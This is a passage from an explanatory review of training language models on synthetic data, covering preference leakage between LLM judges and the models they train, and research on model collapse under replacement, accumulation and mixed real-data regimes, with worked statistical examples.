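If two students are evenly matched, a score of 23.6% means that one judge has the first student winning by 62% to 38% and the other has it losing by the same margin. This is more than enough to change the order of a leaderboard. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 hardly differed, perhaps because their preferences are similar, so using the same model as generator and judge doesn't always produce a measurable effect.

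The researchers then varied the relationship between generator and judge, using the Mistral students and the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini. Leakage was 19% to 22% when the generator had learned from the judge's answers. It was 8.9% when the judge was closely related to the generator, as GPT-4 Turbo is to GPT-4o, and 2.8% when the judge was more distantly related, as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Mixing in data from people or other models reduced leakage proportionally, but there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

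Leakage also depended heavily on how the student learned. When the large models only chose between two existing answers and the students learned from those choices by DPO, leakage fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. Judges evidently pass on less of their preferences by choosing between answers than by writing them. But this was one round of training with one pair of judges, and a chatbot trained for many rounds with the same judge might absorb more.

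The judges didn't seem to recognise their students' answers. When Li and colleagues tested this, the judges did about as well as guessing, or worse. But a small BERT classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their teachers. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, but between Llama and Gemini it fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%.

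### Unrelated judges, panels and human checks

The simplest precaution is to use one judge for training and an unrelated one for testing. Nahhas and colleagues did this with their stories, using a judge from one model family for the training scores and a judge from another to grade the finished ranking models. They never used the second judge to choose settings or decide when to stop training, because its preferences would then have influenced the models it was grading.

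Models from different companies are not necessarily independent, though. Developers seldom disclose their training data, and many models have been trained on other models' output. In the leakage experiment, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 gave nearly the same verdicts on each other's students, despite coming from different companies. If both rated the same habits too highly, replacing one with the other as the test judge would not have revealed the bias.

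A panel of judges helps if its members make different mistakes. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, reach the right majority verdict in 90% of cases:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three language model judges are each right 80% of the time and always make the same mistakes, a panel of all three is also right only 80% of the time and costs three times as much as one judge.

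Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, tested a panel of ten models as judges. They used Elo ratings, which rise or fall after each comparison, and by more when the result is surprising. On the researchers' own questions, the judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average rating from the other judges. The researchers trained a small network to adjust how much each verdict counted, so that every judge's ratings moved towards the panel's average. This narrowed the range to between 15% below and 4% above. It also raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81.

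The adjustment can make an unusually good judge slightly worse, because it pulls that judge towards the average too. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that if most of the judges prefer long answers, the panel will keep that preference and may strengthen it.

Only an outside standard can reveal a bias that all the judges share. For some tasks, such as writing code, a program can check the answer. For most others, the standard has to come from people. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers that people had already compared, in which one answer came from a model, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, that had learned from GPT models. GPT-4 wrongly preferred these models' answers more often than it wrongly preferred the other answers, with a difference of 17.8 percentage points between the two rates. Asking GPT-4 to avoid the bias didn't help, and neither did paraphrasing the answers, despite the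 earlier success with rewriting. Adjusting its scores using a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

Omar and colleagues found that such a check often needs only about 100 items to show that a model can replace a person. But the items have to include the cases in which a judge is likely to be biased. If only five of 100 test answers come from a model that learned from the judge, the judge can favour all five and still pass. A developer who plans to train on a judge's verdicts should therefore have people compare many pairs in which one answer comes from the judge or a model that learned from it. Those people should be experts if the chatbot will give expert advice.

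## The model collapse experiments of Shumailov and colleagues

In most of the cases so far, one model's output trained another model and the process ended there. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each model in a series trains on the output of the one before. They first posted the work in 2023 and introduced the term "model collapse" for the decline they found. They were concerned that if chatbots come to write much of the text online, developers who train on web pages will be training on the output of earlier models.

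### Nine rounds on Wikipedia text

The main experiment used OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with only 125 million parameters, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers first fine-tuned OPT on the real articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, gave the model each block as a prompt and had it write the next 64. This produced an artificial dataset as long as the original. A perfect model would have reproduced the original word for word. They trained the next model on the artificial text, used that model to write a new dataset, and continued for nine rounds. They ran the experiment five times.

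The researchers generated text with beam search instead of drawing tokens at random. The search kept the five most probable partial continuations at each step and returned the most probable one at the end. Like a low temperature, this favours common wording.

To see how well each model still predicted real Wikipedia text, the researchers measured its perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of the penalties used in fine-tuning, where *p* is the probability the model gave each token:

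perplexity = *e*^(average of −ln *p*)

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. The penalties are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91, their average is 2.30, and the perplexity is 10. A model that guessed among ten equally likely tokens each time would have the same perplexity. A lower perplexity means that the model predicts the text better.

| Model | Original text kept | Perplexity on real text |
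|---|---|---|
| OPT before fine-tuning | – | 115 |
| Fine-tuned on the real articles | – | 34 |
| Successors, over nine rounds | None | Up to about 60 |
| Successors, over nine rounds | 10% | Up to about 42 |

When the researchers kept none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. In the other setting, they added a random 10% of the original data in every round, and the models got only slightly worse. The two settings aren't perfectly comparable, because in the second one the researchers also trained the models for ten passes through the data instead of five.

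Even the worst successors predicted Wikipedia much better than OPT had before fine-tuning, so they learned something useful from generated text. Real text entered every round through the prompts, and the researchers continued each chain from the model that did best on real validation data. Without the real prompts and validation data, the models might have degraded more.

The generated text got visibly worse. One prompt was about the builders of medieval parish churches. The first model's continuation was about revival architecture and already contradicted itself by dating an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. The fifth-round model produced a list of 24 languages, and the ninth-round model produced text about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

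Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model, trained on the real articles, to calculate the perplexity of the later models' text. Over the rounds, more passages had very low perplexity, meaning that their wording was highly predictable, but a growing minority had very high perplexity. The first model would almost never have produced these high-perplexity passages, which the later models had learned from the errors of earlier models.

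Much of the generated text was repetitive, a common fault in language models. To test whether repetition caused the decline, the researchers penalised the models for repeating themselves. Perplexity was then double that of the original experiment. Suppressing repetition therefore doesn't prevent collapse, but repetition may still be harmful, because the penalty also forced the models to choose less suitable words.

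### Three sources of error

The paper attributes model collapse to three kinds of error that build up over the rounds.

- **Finite samples.** A dataset contains a limited number of examples, so some rare cases are missing from it by chance. The paper calls this statistical approximation error and considers it the main cause. It would disappear with unlimited data.
- **Limited models.** A model may be too simple to represent the data, which the paper calls functional expressivity error. Suppose business travellers stay at a hotel for one night and families for seven. A single bell curve fitted to these stays peaks at around four nights, which hardly anyone books. If this were the only error, it would do its damage in the first round, because the next model would fit a bell curve to data that already followed one.
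- **Imperfect training.** Even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the training procedure may not find the best solution, for instance because it optimises the wrong objective. The paper calls this functional approximation error.

These errors can also interact. A very flexible model can represent the data better, but it can also reproduce the random noise in its sample more closely and pass that noise on to the next model.

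Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early from late collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tail of the distribution, though its average performance may still look fine. In late collapse, its output has little in common with the original data and usually varies much less. The jackrabbit output is closer to late collapse, although the model could still write grammatical English.

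The paper's proofs cover the simplest case, in which each model learns only from the output of the model before it. The general formula also allows training on older data, but the proofs set that data's share to zero. The original article misstated which terms were zero, and Shumailov and colleagues fixed the error in an *Author Correction* (2025).

### How a rare category disappears

Finite samples can cause collapse even if every model is perfect. Suppose 1% of the reviews a model writes are about bed bugs, and the next model learns from 100 of them. Assume that it copies the shares in its training data exactly. The chance that none of the 100 reviews mentions bed bugs is

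0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366

If that happens, the next model gives the topic a probability of zero and never writes about it. Later models don't either, because the topic is no longer in their training data.

There is also a 37% chance that exactly one review mentions bed bugs, which leaves the share at 1%, and a 26% chance that two or more do, which raises it. On average the share stays at 1%. But even a topic that has grown can later shrink and vanish, and then it can't come back, so the chance that bed bugs have disappeared from the reviews rises to about 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten.

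If the chain continues long enough, only one topic will be left. Each topic's chance of being the one left equals its original share, so in 1% of such chains, every review would eventually be about bed bugs.

How long this takes depends on how common the topic was. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that a word occurring λ times in the original data survives *k* rounds with a probability of at least

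1 − *e*^(−λ/*k*)

A word that occurs 1,000 times therefore has at least a 99.995% chance of surviving 100 rounds, while a word that occurs once has about a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round, whether the dataset has a thousand words or a billion. Suresh and colleagues tested their theory with simple models that predict each word from the few before it, starting from WikiText-2 and generating a million tokens per round. The formula closely matched the number of different words that remained.

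### How variance shrinks

Models trained on numbers collapse in a similar way. For example, a model might fit a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, to the ages of 100 hotel guests. It then generates 100 new ages from the curve, and the next model fits a curve to those.

The standard method, maximum likelihood, estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean is always a little closer to the sampled ages than the true mean is, so the estimate is slightly too low. With *n* ages, it is on average (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true variance, or 0.99 when *n* is 100. The loss compounds:

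0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.134

After 200 rounds, only about 13% of the variance is left on average.

Dividing the sum of squared distances by 99 instead of 100 corrects this bias, making the estimate of the variance right on average. Both the Nature paper and Suresh and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with this correction.

The reason is that random errors multiply. With 100 ages, an estimate is typically about 14% too high or too low. Suppose it is 14% too high in one round and 14% too low in the next:

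1.14 × 0.86 = 0.98

Two errors of equal size in opposite directions together reduce the variance by 2%, or about 1% per round. After 200 rounds, the variance in a typical chain is therefore again about 13% of its original value, even though every estimate was unbiased. The average across chains stays at its original level because a few chains end with a much larger variance than they started with. With the biased estimator, both effects apply, and the variance in a typical chain falls to less than 2% of its original value.

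Suresh and colleagues found that the number of rounds needed for the variance to fall by a given proportion grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. With a million ages per round, the variance would take about two million rounds to fall to 13% of its starting value.

### Collapse in a simple next-token model

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a very simple language model that treats each context (the text before the next token) separately. If a context occurs *n* times in the training data and a token follows it *k* of those times, the model gives that token a probability of *k*/*n* in that context.

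Shumailov and colleagues measured variety by summing the squared probabilities of the possible tokens, which gives the chance that two random draws produce the same token. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, four tokens could follow "So long and thanks for", with probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The squares of these add up to 0.33, so two draws differ 67% of the time.

On average, each training round multiplies this 67% by 1 − 1/*n*. To see why, picture the next model's training data as a bag of *n* tokens, from which it draws one, puts it back and draws again. With probability 1/*n* it draws the same item twice, so the tokens match. Otherwise it has drawn two separate items, which differ as often as two draws from the previous model. After *m* rounds,

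chance of two different tokens = (1 − 1/*n*)^*m* × original chance

If *n* is 100, the chance falls from 67% to 9% after 200 rounds, the same rate at which the variance of the ages fell. But most long contexts are rare even in a huge dataset. If this one occurs only ten times per round, the chance falls to 23% after ten rounds. Seddik and colleagues therefore expect variety in a given context to collapse fairly quickly. The collapse is probably slower in a real network than in their model, because a real network can also learn from similar contexts, such as "thanks for" without "so long".

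They then trained a small GPT-2-style network to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. To isolate the effect of finite samples, they treated this first model as the truth and gave all its successors the same design. When the successors trained only on generated text, their predictions drifted further from the first model's with each round, but the predictions stayed stable when the researchers mixed in real text.

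### Small models, unfiltered text and discarded data

The mathematics shows that a chain of models trained only on its own output must collapse eventually, but it doesn't explain why OPT got so much worse in nine rounds. Over that many rounds, sampling errors would have removed many of the rarest words but barely affected the common ones. The derivations also assume that models generate data at random, whereas OPT used beam search, which leaves out unlikely wording by design. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists such settings among the causes of rare cases disappearing from the next training set. Much of the damage to OPT probably came from beam search and the weaknesses of a very small model.

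The experiment was harsher than ordinary training in other ways too. Nobody filtered the generated text, so passages like the one about jackrabbits went into the next training set. In one setting the researchers discarded all the original articles, and in the other they used only a tenth of them in each round. On the web, old human writing stays available when new machine-written pages appear. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that later work proposes keeping some of the earlier human data.

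In the Nature paper, Shumailov and colleagues describe collapse as inevitable and the defects it causes as irreversible. This is true of their mathematical models, in which every round replaces all the data. The OPT experiment supports a narrower claim, that a small model's unfiltered output makes poor training data for its successors and that the harm grows over several rounds. They wrote that they could easily repeat the experiment with larger models trained from scratch, but decided against it because of the carbon emissions. The experiment doesn't show how fast a large model would degrade, or whether it would degrade if a developer filtered the data.

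### Rare constructions disappear first

Perplexity is an average over all tokens, so it can hide the loss of rare ones. Later researchers have looked more directly at what disappears. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2024), an early study, found that the vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning of generated text became less varied over the rounds.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, used Llama 2 and Mistral, which have seven billion parameters each and are much larger than OPT-125m. They generated 50,000 passages per round for ten rounds, sampling at a temperature of 0.8. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original pretrained model, so any change had to come through the data.

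They counted 50 types of English sentence construction and sorted them into four groups by frequency. With Llama 2, the rarest group kept 32% of its original diversity after ten rounds, while the most common group kept 88%. Constructions that depend on what the speaker wants to emphasise were among the first to disappear, including rhetorical questions and sentences like "It was the pool that was closed". These constructions lasted 4.2 rounds on average, compared with 8.7 for basic patterns such as a subject, a verb and an object.

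In a set of 200 English verbs, half of them irregular, the share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87%. Rare irregular forms disappeared first. By the third round the models were writing "wringed" for "wrung", while "went" mostly survived all ten rounds. The researchers found the same trend in German and Turkish.

Guo and colleagues explain this with a theory about how human languages change. In laboratory experiments, one person learns an invented language, the next person learns from what the first one produced, and so on. The language becomes simpler and more regular, because irregular forms are harder to learn and pass on. It ends up too simple to express much unless people also have to use it to communicate.

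The researchers therefore predicted that sentence structure would become more systematic at first and then less so. They measured how closely similarities in meaning matched similarities in structure. For Llama 2, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third round, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. To check that the rise didn't come only from cleaning up messy human text, they repeated the experiment with artificial texts that were completely regular from the start. This time the correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. A rise of 0.02 is weak support for such a distinctive prediction, though the later fall is clear in both experiments.

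Filtering made a larger difference. The researchers had a bigger model score the passages, for example on whether a reader could use them to answer questions. When they kept the best 70%, the correlation was still 0.48 after ten rounds, compared with 0.33 when they kept a random 70%. Guo and colleagues see the scoring as a substitute for the need to communicate. A simpler explanation is that the filter removed bad text before the next model could learn from it. Either way, the result shows that how much a seven-billion-parameter model declines depends heavily on whether its output is filtered for quality.

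### Bias in generated biographies

Repeatedly training a model on its own output can also strengthen stereotypes. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested this in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 short, human-written professional biographies, covering 28 occupations in equal numbers. They then had the model write new biographies and trained it further on those, repeating this for five rounds and discarding the old synthetic data each time.

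In one version of the experiment, the model received the first 30 tokens of each real biography and wrote the rest. People had therefore written nearly half of the average "synthetic" biography. For comparison, the researchers trained a model repeatedly on only the real biographies.

After each round, the model read real biographies it had not seen and chose between the correct occupation and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each of the 28 occupations, the researchers compared the model's accuracy for men and for women. They combined the differences into one gap by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives large differences more weight. They also tested the model's general knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

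| Times trained | Gap, human data | Gap, synthetic data | MMLU, human data | MMLU, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (human data for both) | 13.2 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 38.2 | 39.5 |
| 4 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 36.3 | 35.5 |
| 5 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
| 6 | – | 19.4 | – | 32.1 |

The model's general knowledge declined almost as much with human biographies as with synthetic data, so most of that loss came from repeatedly training a small model on a narrow subject. But the gap between men and women grew only with synthetic data. By the end, the model recognised female nurses 43 percentage points more often than male nurses, up from 9 points after the first training on human data. For professors, the gap in favour of men grew from 22 points to 31.

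The gap also grew when the researchers restarted from the same base model in every round, so the biographies must have carried the bias. In that version the gap peaked at 18.3 points, and general knowledge fell much less, to 39.1%.

The results were less consistent when the model wrote whole biographies after reading three real examples. The gap rose to 18.8 points in the second round and then shrank to 13.5 by the fifth. By then, the model's MMLU score had fallen to 24.6%, about what guessing would give, and it identified occupations correctly less often. A model that makes more mistakes about everyone can have a smaller gap without being any fairer. The gap for single occupations also varied a lot. In the version with 30 real tokens, the model was 21 points better at recognising female fashion models than male ones in the fourth round, but 24 points better at recognising male ones in the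 fifth. The overall increase is therefore better evidence than the figure for any one round or occupation.

None of this showed up in perplexity, which improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the version with 30 real tokens while the gap was growing. Proskurina and colleagues measured perplexity on each round's training data, and generated biographies are increasingly easy to predict. Shumailov and colleagues measured it on real Wikipedia text, where it got worse.

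## Whether keeping real data prevents collapse

Most of the chains of models in the previous section discarded each round's data before the next round began, but old pages usually stay on the web. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared two ways of choosing training data. Replacement trains each model only on the output of the model before it. Accumulation trains each model on the original data plus the output of all earlier models.

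### Stories, molecules and faces

The researchers trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of very simple children's stories. After each round, the newest model generated a dataset as large as the original. They then trained a new model from scratch, either on that dataset alone or on the original and all the generated datasets so far.

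With replacement, the loss on held-out original stories (the average penalty from which perplexity is calculated) rose over the rounds for every model. By the eighth round, the largest model was producing made-up words such as "possibilitant". With accumulation, the loss stayed level or fell. Lowering the temperature sped up the decline under replacement, as one would expect if the disappearance of rare wording causes part of it.

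Accumulation also gives later models more data to learn from. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers grew the generated dataset to the same size but left out all the older data. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the amount of data explains only part of the difference.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic. The researchers chose it because even very small models can learn to write coherent stories from it. But stories this simple probably contain few of the rare constructions in human text that disappear first during model collapse, so the experiment is a weak test of whether accumulation protects them.

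The team also tested a diffusion model that generates the shapes of molecules, and its loss stayed roughly the same over eight rounds of accumulation. With photographs of faces, the loss rose even under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and other accessories disappeared, even though the original photographs were in every training set.

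### Why errors add up under replacement

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference using linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of features. Suppose a hotel's nightly price depends on ten features, such as its size and distance from the beach, plus random noise. The first model estimates the ten weights from real prices. It then generates new prices for the same hotels by applying its estimated weights and adding fresh noise, and the next model estimates the weights from the generated prices.

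Let *w*\* be the true weights, and let *eᵢ* be the error that round *i*'s noise causes when a model is fitted to that round's data alone. The first model's weights are *w*\* + *e*₁. Each model's invented prices reflect its own weights, so a model fitted only to round *n*'s data has weights *wₙ*₋₁ + *eₙ*. Under replacement, every error therefore stays in the chain:

*wₙ* = *w*\* + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *eₙ*

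The errors are independent, so their variances add. After *n* rounds, the expected squared error is *n* times what it was after the first. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe proved this in earlier work.

Under accumulation, the model is fitted to *n* datasets at once. They all contain the same hotels, so the result is the average of the *n* separate fits. The average of the first *n* − 1 fits is the previous model, *wₙ*₋₁, which gives

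*wₙ* = [(*n* − 1) × *wₙ*₋₁ + (*wₙ*₋₁ + *eₙ*)] ÷ *n* = *wₙ*₋₁ + *eₙ*/*n*

The second round's error now counts for half, the third round's for a third, and so on. After squaring, the total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

times the first-round error. However long this sum continues, it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

The first-round error is σ²*d* ÷ (*T* − *d* − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise, *d* the number of features and *T* the number of samples per round. With 10 features and 111 samples, it is 10/100, or 0.1 times the noise variance. The table shows how the error changes from round to round, in units of the noise variance. In the middle column, each model trains only on the previous model's output, but the dataset grows by 111 samples every round.

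| Round | Replacement | Replacement with growing datasets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.146 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.36 | 0.160 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.163 |
| Limit | None | None | 0.164 |

With growing datasets, the errors add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows very slowly but without limit. If the datasets grew with the square of the round number, the sum would be the same as under accumulation, and even replacement would be safe. But the twentieth dataset would have to be 400 times as large as the first. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) examines how fast datasets must grow to prevent collapse and finds that they must grow even faster if the estimates are biased.

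The exact formula holds when the true relationship is linear, the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, each round has at least *d* + 2 samples, and the models use no regularisation (no penalty for large weights). Dey and Donoho (2024) extended the bound to a wider class of statistical models in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*.

The bound also depends on the errors being random. If every round pushed a weight in the same direction by *b*, the total under accumulation would be *b* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. It would reach 3.6*b* after 20 rounds, compared with 20*b* under replacement. Always sampling a language model at a low temperature produces a consistent error of this kind. A similar error may explain why the generated faces kept getting slowly worse.

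### Three ways of using data

*Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICML 2025) repeated the comparison on three kinds of task that Shumailov and colleagues had used to demonstrate collapse.

The simplest task was to fit bell curves. In the earlier example with 100 guests' ages, replacement multiplied the average variance by 0.99 in every round. Under accumulation, round *k* multiplies it by only 1 − 1/(100*k*²), which is 0.99 in the first round, 0.9975 in the second and 0.9989 in the third. For *n* samples per round, Kazdan and colleagues proved that the average variance approaches

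sin(π/√*n*) ÷ (π/√*n*)

times its original value. This is 98% for 100 samples and 84% for ten, so accumulation removes most of the damage but not quite all of it.

Another task was kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every data point and adds up the bumps. To generate a new point, the program picks an old one and moves it slightly at random, so under replacement every round blurs the data further. The loss on real data rose quickly under replacement on all four toy datasets, which had shapes such as circles and crescents. Under accumulation the loss stayed fairly stable, and it sometimes fell below the loss from real data alone because the generated points filled gaps between the real ones. With the simplest rule for choosing the width of the bumps, the loss could grow without limit under accumulation, but very slowly.

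For the language-model task, the team fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2, in versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of instructions and answers. Over ten rounds, the loss on real data rose when each round's synthetic data replaced the earlier data, and stayed stable when it was added to the earlier data. These models are up to 200 times as large as the OPT model in the original experiment, so collapse under replacement isn't limited to very small models.

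Accumulation takes more compute with each round, though. The tenth model trains on ten datasets, and the whole chain processes 55 datasets instead of 10. Kazdan and colleagues therefore added a third arrangement that keeps compute fixed. All the data accumulates in a pool, but each model trains on a random sample of constant size. By the tenth round, only about a tenth of the 12,500 examples in the sample would be real.

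They tested this on the same three tasks, linear regression, and small models trained on TinyStories. In all five settings, the loss was higher than with full accumulation and lower than with replacement. It rose gradually and then usually levelled off, whereas under replacement it typically kept rising.

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, consider the fixed-budget arrangement the closest to practice. Public descriptions of the GPT, Llama and Phi models suggest that developers reuse some old datasets and add new web text, although companies have disclosed little about their training data since 2023. But budgets have also grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama to 15 trillion for Llama 3.

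### How 1% of synthetic data can stop progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) were much more pessimistic. In *Strong Model Collapse*, they showed that if even a small, fixed share of the training data is synthetic, enlarging the training set eventually stops improving the model. Their abstract gives 1% as an example, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the figure as 0.1%. The theorem covers any fixed share above zero, so neither figure is a threshold.

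The researchers analyze a single model trained once on a mixture of real and synthetic data, rather than a chain of models. They ask what happens as the total amount of data grows. Suppose each extra star really adds $50 to the price of a hotel room, but $60 in the synthetic data. If a tenth of the data is synthetic, the model's estimate approaches $51 rather than $50 as the data grows.

In general, the test error has the two usual parts, one from the model's limitations and one from random noise, plus a third part caused by the synthetic data. When there is far more data than there are features, this third part is approximately

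(share of synthetic data)² × mismatch

The mismatch is the expected squared difference between the predictions of the real and synthetic relationships. The share of synthetic data is squared because a model trained on 10% synthetic data moves a tenth of the way towards the wrong answer, and the error is the square of that distance.

How much this matters depends on the amount of data. In the earlier example with ten features, if the mismatch is as large as the noise variance, the third part of the error is about 0.0001 with 1% synthetic data.

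| Total samples | Error, all real | Error, 1% synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0103 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 10 million | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

At 1,000 samples, the synthetic data makes almost no difference. At 10 million, it makes the error about 100 times as large, and collecting more data in the same proportions won't help. But the error is still tiny. "Strong" collapse means that the model stops improving, which can happen when it is already very good.

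Giving the synthetic data less weight doesn't prevent collapse unless that weight shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. Dohmatob and colleagues also found that larger models usually degrade more when the synthetic data differs greatly from the real data, though this can reverse once a model is big enough to fit every training example exactly. Experiments with GPT-2 on another collection of simple stories supported the theory.

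Dohmatob and colleagues count as synthetic any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, so their theorem is not specific to language models. Careless human labels or reviews from a different country than the test data would have the same effect as model-generated data.

### What counts as collapse

The two results seem to contradict each other, but both are right because the teams define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that grows without limit from round to round, and they find that a model can avoid this even as the synthetic share of its data approaches 100%. Dohmatob and colleagues say a model has collapsed when more data no longer reduces its error, and they find that even 1% synthetic data is enough to cause this.

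*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) defines collapse differently, as an error much larger than the model would have with the same amount of real data. The table applies four definitions to the regression example after 20 rounds of accumulation, when 111 of the model's 2,220 samples are real.

| Collapse means that | In the example | Collapse? |
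|---|---|---|
| The error grows without limit (Gerstgrasser and colleagues) | It never exceeds 0.164 | No |
| The model becomes useless (Kazdan and colleagues) | The error is 0.16 of the noise variance | No |
| More data doesn't reduce the error (Dohmatob and colleagues) | 0.10 with 111 samples, 0.16 with 2,220 | Yes |
| The error is far above that of an all-real dataset (Wu and colleagues) | 0.16, compared with 0.0045 | Yes |

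Accumulation therefore prevented a disaster, but the 2,109 invented prices made the model worse than it had been after the first round. They couldn't have helped, since any information they contained about hotels was already in the first 111 prices.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and showed that the same results can count as collapse under one and not under another. Some definitions concern variety instead of error, and would count the loss of glasses from the generated faces as collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* looks at single chains instead of the average over many. A single chain can behave differently from the average, as happened for the bell curves with an unbiased estimate of the variance.

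The right comparison for a developer depends on what data is available. An all-real dataset of the same size is a useful standard if the developer could collect more real data or filter out the synthetic data. If all the available real data is already in use, the relevant comparison is with training on that data alone. Kazdan and colleagues found that adding a small amount of synthetic data reduced the loss on real data when real data was scarce, but that adding any synthetic data increased it when real data was plentiful.

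### One real data point per round

News reports in 2026 suggested that a very small amount of real data might be enough. According to King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), a single data point from outside prevents collapse "in all cases". The underlying research is *Lost in Retraining* by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025). A later version, with a fourth author, appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026.

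The mathematics covers exponential families, a class of fairly simple distributions in which a few averages of the data contain everything a model needs to learn. The main examples are the Poisson distribution, which describes counts, and the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets. King's College London also mentions evidence for restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network. None of these results cover large language models. Jangjoo and colleagues note that such networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes. Roland Moore-Colyer reported in Live Science that the team plans to test larger models next.

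Suppose the number of complaints a hotel receives each day follows a Poisson distribution with an average of four. A model estimates the average from real days, generates 1,000 artificial days, estimates the average again from those, and so on. The estimate drifts at random until it reaches zero, and from then on the model generates only days without complaints.

Adding one real day to the 1,000 artificial ones in every round prevents collapse. The real day pulls the estimate only slightly towards the true value, but each round's random drift is also small, and over many rounds the two balance. Jangjoo and colleagues derived the estimate's long-run distribution and found that it doesn't depend on the number of artificial days per round, so one real day is enough even among a million artificial ones.

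But preventing collapse in this sense does not make the model accurate. In the hotel example, the formula gives estimates centred on four with a standard deviation of 1.4. In about three rounds out of ten, the estimate would be below 2.6 or above 5.4. This is no better than estimating the average from two real days alone. If the hotel kept its real days, it would have 100 after 100 rounds, and an estimate from those would have a standard deviation of 0.2.

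Jangjoo and colleagues also found that a prior, an initial assumption about the likely values, can sometimes replace the outside data. This worked for the Ising model, but the prior they tried for the Poisson distribution did not stop the average from reaching zero. A prior also shifts the model towards the assumed values. The 2025 version of the paper is more cautious than the press release, and says that the effect of outside data depends on the model and the data's source.

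Other theoretical work also shows that a small but steady supply of real data changes the outcome. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proved that even a small contribution from an outside source changes a chain's long-run behaviour. He still calls the result "degeneration", to distinguish it from collapse. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies bell curves fitted to a mixture of real and generated points, without labels showing which are which. The estimates still approach the truth if a fixed share of the data is real, or if that share shrinks towards zero slowly enough, but they take longer to do so when there is less real data.

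### Models that learn from each other

So far, each chain has involved a single line of models. The web mixes text from many companies' models, so a new model may train on the output of competing models as well as that of its own predecessors.

Vu and colleagues simulated this with two copies of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They fine-tuned one on science questions, the other on school maths problems, and both on a collection of books. In every round, each model completed prompts from its own dataset, and the output went into a common pool. The researchers then trained both models further on different mixtures of original and generated data. The table gives the loss on each subject, where lower is better.

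| Model and subject | Start | After 15 rounds, no generated data | Half generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Maths model on maths | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on maths | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Maths model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When half the training data was generated, each model got much better at the other's subject and hardly any worse at its own. Neither model had access to the other's private dataset, so the generated text must have contained some of the information in that dataset. In the regression example, by contrast, the invented prices came from data the model already had.

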